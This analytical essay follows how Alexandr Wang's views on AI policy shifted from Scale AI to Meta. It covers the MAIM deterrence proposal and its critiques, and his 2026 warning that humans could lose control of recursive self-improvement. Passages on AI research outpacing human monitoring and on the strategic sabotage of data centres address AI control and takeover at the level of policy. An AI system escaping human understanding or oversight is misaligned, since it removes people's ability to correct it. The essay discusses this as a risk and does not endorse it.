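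The reserve makes sense as a way to help agencies use AI, but it's much less clear that it would help America build better models. Wang's theory is that models lack the reasoning that nobody wrote down, and an archive of government records wouldn't supply it. In CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), his host compares the idea to the national petroleum reserve, and Wang replies, "Data's the new oil, as they say." But unlike oil, data can be stolen without removing the original. Wang had warned ChinaTalk about this risk with AI models, and a single store of all relevant government data would be an attractive target.

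Congress liked him. The Japan Times reported that lawmakers welcomed his advice, and one told him, "You're becoming a regular up here."

### If AGI is near

Wang's most drastic proposals assumed that AGI would arrive by 2027, as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, had predicted. Schneider had asked him to suppose this was right. Wang called Aschenbrenner a good friend but thought the prediction less likely to come true than Aschenbrenner did. He had started out in self-driving cars, where people promised full autonomy in two years and it took ten, and he expected AGI to be late too, though not by very much. Still, he thought AGI by 2027 was a real enough possibility to plan for.

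If AGI were close, Wang said, the government should "lock down the labs". It could put one agency in charge of security at all of them, or set up a government laboratory as their parent organisation. He accepted that this would slow down commercial use, because China can steal any product that a company releases. With security this poor, he said, "there's no way that the United States will win." He gave the example of Leon Ding, a Google engineer arrested over stolen chip designs and code. According to Wang, Ding had pasted the material into Apple Notes, exported it as PDFs and walked out.

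He also wanted huge investments in chips and even bigger ones in power. Over the previous decade, he said, China had added as much electricity supply as the entire American grid. At CSIS he said Huawei's new system offered roughly twice the computing power of Nvidia's best for five times the electricity, or two and a half times as much electricity per calculation. He called this "almost a perfect trade" for a country that builds power stations quickly. But Huawei also has to make enough chips. A year earlier he had put its output at about 100,000 a quarter against Nvidia's million, and said America should start to worry at a ratio of three to one.

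His biggest claim, made to ChinaTalk, was that with advanced AI one could imagine that nuclear deterrence "doesn't even really matter". He reasoned that AI could hack better than any human, control drone swarms, monitor the whole battlefield and perhaps neutralise an enemy's arsenal.

For that to happen, the attacker would have to find the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear powers hide for this very reason, and destroy them all before anyone could order a launch. Or it would have to disable the enemy's command system without being noticed, and shoot down whatever still got through. The attack would have to work almost perfectly the first time, with no realistic rehearsal. A defence that stops 99% of 600 warheads still lets six through, which would be enough to deter nearly any government. The enemy would also have to refrain from adding missiles or taking its command system offline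 while the attacker built all this.

Experts disagree about whether superintelligence could do it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the main advantage would be speed, because a country with superhuman scientists could invent and field new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the think tank RAND, Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and points out that people still have to test discoveries and manufacture the results. His view seems more plausible for the next few years, at least for anything as big as a missile shield, but a government that fears for its arsenal may act before it knows who is right.

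### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

That fear is the starting point of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang published in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, former head of Google. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. The name is a play on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

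The argument is that a country that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other country, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promises, so they would act before finding out which would happen. They could do so because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to put underground and chips from a fragile supply chain, and the labs have poor security. Because each side knows this about the other, neither tries to gain a monopoly.

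Sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in a training run, escalate to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres, and end in hostilities unrelated to AI. To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance what would provoke them, build data centres away from cities, and work towards inspections. They say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist and aren't calling for attacks.

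The strategy has two other parts. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, for example by tracking advanced chips and protecting models from theft. Competitiveness means making more chips at home, securing the supply of drones and using AI throughout the economy and the armed forces. The competitiveness measures resemble Wang's earlier proposals.

The paper also argues against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, a national programme to build it before China does. Soviet spies infiltrated the original project despite its remote desert site. A new one would need data centres that would be hard to hide from a rival, and the paper considers it implausible that any lab could keep out a superpower's spies. China would expect to end up either under American control or at the mercy of an AI that nobody controls, so it would have strong reason to sabotage the project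 before it succeeded.

This is a marked change for Wang, who grew up in Los Alamos and had suggested a government parent laboratory less than a year before. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a government could protect its labs without seeking a monopoly, but they require different levels of security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that deterrence by sabotage needs labs secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet vulnerable enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage. Wang had wanted the labs secured against China in particular.

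### Can America win without a monopoly?

MAIM doesn't obviously fit with "America must win the AI war", the slogan Wang had advertised only six weeks earlier. Perhaps he had accepted a limit on the race. If China can wreck any American bid for dominance, America can't win in the 2022 essay's sense, in which the winner gets 50 years of dominance.

The paper suggests a milder reading, that America can compete as long as it doesn't seek a monopoly. On this reading, it should make more chips, build more drones and adopt AI faster than China, but it shouldn't let AI systems take over AI research in the hope of gaining a lead no one else can close. The letter to Trump broadly fits this reading, since it was mostly about electricity, data and government efficiency.

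Wang's own statements that spring fit the deterrence theory less well. The first pillar of his April testimony was "Dominate", and he endorsed Trump's goal of "global AI dominance". At CSIS he said that AI might have a "winner-take-all sort of dynamic", because systems that improve quickly keep pulling ahead. If he was right, ordinary competition can turn into a monopoly without anyone planning it, so China has a reason to sabotage ordinary competition too. It is hard to say how much of the deterrence theory was Wang's own. Neither his written testimony nor the CSIS talk mentions MAIM, and when Hendrycks answered the critics that September, his co-author was Adam Khoja.

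### Would the threats work?

The milder reading requires that rivals can recognise a bid for monopoly. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts this with MAD, where the red line is a nuclear attack, which nobody can mistake for something else. MAIM's main candidate for a red line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI carries out the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same.

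The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI, doubts that this line is usable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that labs automate their research bit by bit, so a rival may never be able to say on what day the line was crossed. A model that is better at programming is also better at AI research, even if its developers only wanted to sell a programming tool. Waiting for full automation also delays any response until the last possible moment.

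Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That's a fair point about vagueness, but everyone would notice a blackout, and it would be harder to tell whether a lab had fully automated its research. A lab that left a few people in charge of thousands of AIs doing the research could deny full automation, perhaps truthfully.

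Deterrence also requires rivals to see what each other is doing. According to a critique in AI Frontiers, a magazine Hendrycks edits, American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing project and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or they might watch the chips and miss a new algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. If the final steps to superintelligence took days, even good intelligence could come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have those steps taking months to years, and that inspections would help. But MIRI considers this circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when to threaten it.

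Even if they do find out in time, MIRI thinks sabotage would only slow a project down. Developers can go back to the last good copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A government that believes world dominance is at stake may race anyway and accept the delay. Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim that MAIM would stop every determined racer, but they argue that it would force the racer to spend money on protection instead of research, and that a state which hardens its data centres and refuses to talk reveals its intentions. The second argument is weak, because a state that only fears sabotage would also harden its data centres.

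Mazarr worries most about war by mistake. MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM works by threatening to strike first, on evidence that will always be ambiguous. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is about pre-emption, but say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives them some support. It is sceptical of MAIM and expects it to be temporary, but finds that an all-out race raises the risk of escalation too. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore have a good case that MAIM is better than a race with no rules, but a weaker one for their title's claim that it is the best option.

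Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse and harden their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first, and say outright that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race. MIRI wants to keep the threats but draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, because these are far easier to monitor than research. That would solve much of the red-line problem, but it would also rule out much of what Wang asked Congress to build.

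## What Wang has said since joining Meta

In June 2025, two months after he had urged Congress to help America dominate AI, Wang left Scale for Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang took charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Scale's customers had been AI companies and the Pentagon, while Meta's apps reach three and a half billion people a day, most of whom are not American and have no obvious reason to want America to win the AI race.

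### Superintelligence as a personal assistant

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Wang described Los Alamos, where he grew up, as a place where scientists study the human genome, vaccines and space. He said his mother studies how plasma behaves inside stars. According to The Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang's Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026), growing up there led him to believe that anything is possible and that science should serve society. He did not mention the atomic bomb, although his 2022 essay had described Los Alamos as its birthplace and used the bomb as a precedent for AI.

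His examples were now software that outlines tumours in medical scans, a similar tool that helps farmers check their crops, and speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages. "Our vision is personal superintelligence," he said, meaning AI that knows a person's goals and helps with them, for example by planning their diet or contacting venues for an event.

This is a much milder use of the word. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang co-wrote less than a year earlier, says states might bomb data centres to stop a rival from getting superintelligence first. A diet planner would give them no reason to do that. An Indian who gets a good assistant also takes nothing away from an American who has one, so countries have much less reason to race.

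Wang explained Meta's choice to the podcaster David Senra in October 2026, in an interview that appears in Chinese in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). He said that before the Scale deal he had told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that Meta would be in an unusual position if AGI arrived, because AGI would take over the things people have to do and people already used Meta's apps for things they wanted to do. He and others then helped Zuckerberg write a memo on personal superintelligence in the summer of 2025.

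The competitor Wang described to Senra was Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its lead in programming early in 2026 had drawn the whole industry into building coding agents, and he thought Meta should build a personal agent instead. The programme notes for Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), an interview from May, name OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet as the companies Meta had to catch. The notes list only highlights of the 83-minute conversation, such as Wang's feud with OpenAI's Sam Altman, so China may well have come up. Still, the race Wang is working on seems to be mostly between American companies, which is roughly what critics of the US–China race story had been saying.

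### Beijing blocks the Manus deal

The rivalry with China still affected Meta's business. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, a Chinese-founded company whose AI agent does jobs such as programming, market research and budgeting. Wang welcomed the team. On 27 April 2026 China's National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning body, prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to undo it. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) puts the likely price at more than $2 billion.

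Manus had tried to escape both governments' control by moving to Singapore, but the move had clearly not put it beyond Beijing's reach. In July 2025 it closed its Chinese offices and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore. According to Crellin, this got it around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on moving technology and capital abroad. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain. After the order, Meta replied that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution".

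It is hard to say which side of an AI war Manus was on. It had no model of its own. Its team came from China, built its agent on Western models, moved to a third country and sold the company to an American one. The people involved behaved like people in any other technology business, but a government turned the sale into a contest between nations.

Beijing's decision still fits what Wang used to say. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China views AI talent and capabilities as "a core national security asset". Wang took a similar view in 2024, when he told ChinaTalk that America should take in as much top Chinese talent as possible. Buying Manus would have brought in a whole team at once. If experts matter as much as Wang argued, China had a good reason to stop the sale.

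The ban probably did little to keep Meta out of agents. Wang told Senra that his colleagues built a prototype of a personal agent in one or two weeks in February 2026, two months before Beijing's order. Meta launched it as Muse seven months later, with fewer than 200 people working on it. He credited the idea to OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the programmer Peter Steinberger. The ban may also have hurt China, because founders who hope to sell to an American company now have a reason to leave China earlier, before they have built much that Beijing could stop them from selling.

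### "The most capable US open-weight model"

Wang still makes national comparisons when announcing products. On 15 October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model for programming and long tasks. Wang wrote on X that it "is the most capable US open-weight model to date", according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

This was true, but only because he limited the claim to US models. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) agrees that Muse Spark Open is the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". He adds that without it and Beam, which the start-up Reflection announced the same week, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one. By his estimate, the gap between the best American and Chinese open models has roughly halved, which leaves the American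 ones "behind but relevant". The Chinese models ahead of them had come out two and three months earlier. Meta said that Muse Spark Open rivals the leading Chinese open models and sometimes beats them. Meta and Lambert can both be right, since a model can win on some tests and still be weaker overall.

The release is a better answer to the question Wang faced in Doha than his reply there. He had said that nearly every country would end up building its AI on American or Chinese technology. A company that wants to run a strong model on its own machines, where no foreign government can monitor its use or switch it off, has mostly had to choose a Chinese model. Meta says Muse Spark Open can run on two of Apple's desktop computers.

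The release of Muse Spark Open fits less well with his 2024 call to lock down the labs against Chinese theft, since nobody needs to steal a model that anyone can download. Meta limits the problem by keeping its best models closed. Three days before the open release, it announced two of them, Wonder and Wonder Full, which it said rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Meta's AI chief said the company will not open its strongest models but will keep releasing good open ones, according to IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026). If Lambert is right that Chinese open models are still ahead, China gains little from Muse Spark Open.

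Zuckerberg made the company's wider argument for spreading AI in a long essay published in August 2026. He wrote that the best path was "delivering superintelligence to everyone", and that it was "inherently problematic" to think only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026) reports that he was surprised AI developers' own discussion was so "filled with doom". International Business Times' *Meta Shares Rise After Open Sourcing a Powerful AI* (2026) reports that Meta's shares rose after it said, also in August, that it would open-source Muse Spark 1.2, and presents the decision as a way to compete with Chinese models.

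These are Zuckerberg's words, not Wang's. They are also hard to reconcile with "America must win the AI war". If everyone gets superintelligence, that presumably includes the Chinese, and then America can't use it to dominate them.

### "Superintelligence is Arriving"

Three months later, Wang published a warning of his own. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. *La superintelligence arrive* (Sola, 2026) describes a proof of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics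 library, verified the proof. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

Wang's essay, *Superintelligence is Arriving*, appeared on X on 22 November. He starts from the idea that the Riemann Hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised. His professors at MIT used to say that the hardest problems in nearly every other field were "easier", apart from difficulties such as experiments and data. Wang writes that by December 2024 models could already solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. He says the hardest of these take more raw intelligence than the problems top engineers and business people face day to day. IANS's *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (2026) reports these points.

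Wang concludes from this that intelligence no longer limits AI. He says the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and that models are therefore "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*).

The argument is good as far as intelligence goes, but the obstacles he lists at the end could be very large. A computer can check a proof completely, so a model can try thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail. But an experiment in AI research may occupy many expensive chips for weeks and still give an unclear result. Sola adds that energy, chips and money limit the labs however clever their models are. Alpöge also did part of the work himself. He says he chose the two ideas to combine and guided Claude to the right setting before Claude pulled far ahead of him.

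Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could wipe out humanity, gives a reason to side with Wang. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods behind the proof should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Much of AI research can be tested. To test a new training method, for example, researchers can train two small models and see which does better. It is much harder to test whether a research project is worth choosing or whether a model is safe.

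Wang also returned to the atomic bomb, writing that building one is "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis". He may be right about the intellectual difficulty, but most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories to produce uranium and plutonium. Building such factories is still the main obstacle for other countries that want a bomb, and it can hold a country back long after it has worked out the science. Wang now uses the bomb to show how far AI has gone beyond what people can do, whereas in 2022 he used it to show how much power a new technology could give America.

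### Keeping control

The essay is more pessimistic about what happens after AI takes over AI research. Wang found it "hard to imagine" that humanity could keep control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people in every field. His reason, reported in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* (Kanchwala, 2026), is that research could move too fast for people to understand or monitor. Without understanding how AIs designed the newest model, people couldn't be confident about what it would do.

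Wang then criticised his own industry, calling it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He wanted the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its "default path", and thought what people did over the next year would matter a great deal.

The phrase "fully unconstrained" commits Wang to little, since hardly anyone defends recursive self-improvement with no constraints. People disagree about which constraints would be enough and who should impose them, and the published excerpts of the essay don't settle either question.

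The excerpts also don't mention China, a race between countries or an international agreement. This is only moderate evidence that the full essay omits them, because reporters picked the most alarming lines and could have skipped a paragraph on China. But they are unlikely to have all missed it if Wang had repeated or retracted his slogan, "America must win the AI war."

Leaving out China would be a serious gap in the argument. The obvious objection to American companies slowing down is that Chinese ones won't, and Wang spent three years making a version of that objection. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If the "whole industry" has to leave the default path, that includes Zhipu and Tencent.

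There were some signs that month that governments might help. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, President Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. A few days before, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. These signs are still weak. China's own record of the meeting adds little detail, and the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down and may not reflect a change in policy. But in 2023 Wang had said it would be "a stretch" to put the two countries on the same team about controlling AI, and the idea had become at least slightly more plausible by the time he wrote his essay.

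### The reaction

The essay had more than 8 million views within half a day. Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for President Obama, called it "f—ing madness" and wanted elected officials to stop the labs from handing control to machines. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, asked how many more warnings it would take before everyone responded. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

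None of the reactions that Lichtenberg and Giella quote mentions China. Politicians welcomed Wang back and asked how to win when he talked to them about an AI war, but when he talked about losing control of AI, people on the left and right asked why anyone was letting his company build it.

Wang replied to Favreau that "this path is not inevitable" and that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". He mentioned that Meta had delayed Muse for months and that Zuckerberg had called for every lab, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of its computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI with AI.

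The first example is weaker than it sounds, at least if he meant the seven months he had described to Senra in October. In that interview, the problem was reliability. His team had a list of more than a hundred things the agent had to do well, and early versions fell short on about twenty. People had given up on other agents because those agents kept making mistakes, and Meta didn't want to lose users the same way. Unreliability is a good reason to delay a product, but it has little to do with whether humanity keeps control of superintelligence.

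Zuckerberg's proposal is more relevant, because automated AI research needs a lot of computing power. But limiting the share that goes to self-improvement doesn't limit the total amount. Meta expects to spend $135 to 145 billion this year on data centres and other long-term investments. If a tenth of that went to self-improvement, it would come to around $14 billion, and the vast majority would still go to customers. The rule would also restrict Meta less than it would most labs, since Meta has billions of customers to serve.

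### Why his message changed

The simplest explanation is that Wang changed jobs. At Scale, he asked Congress for military data, which Scale prepared. At Meta, he describes superintelligence as a consumer product, which is what Meta sells, and recommends that computing power go to customers. The job change explains well why he no longer mentions drone swarms. It explains the November essay less well, because his boss had complained about talk of doom only three months earlier, and an executive who just wanted to please him is unlikely to have written that humanity might lose control.

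Meta's worldwide business probably matters too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of Wang's job. More than half a billion Indians use Meta's apps, and a speech to them about American dominance would have been odd. An unfriendly audience in Doha had not put Wang off, and two months later he told Congress to "dominate", but by 2026 foreign audiences were also his customers. He still says "US" when those customers are developers choosing between open models.

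Faster progress explains the timing of the November essay, which came two days after the proof and starts from it, but it can't explain the speech in India nine months earlier. It also doesn't explain his conclusion, because the same premise about timing had earlier led him to nearly opposite advice. When Schneider asked him in 2024 to suppose that AGI was close, Wang wanted to lock down the labs so that America would win. In 2026 he thought superintelligence really was close, and he asked the industry to change course.

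That makes a real change of mind more plausible, but if there was one, it may have started before Meta. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang put his name to three months before he changed jobs, warned in March 2025 that a race to superintelligence could end with nobody in control. He went back to talking about dominance the next month, so it is hard to know how much weight he gave the warning. A better test would be whether he now supports an agreement with China that also binds American labs, even if America loses some of its lead.
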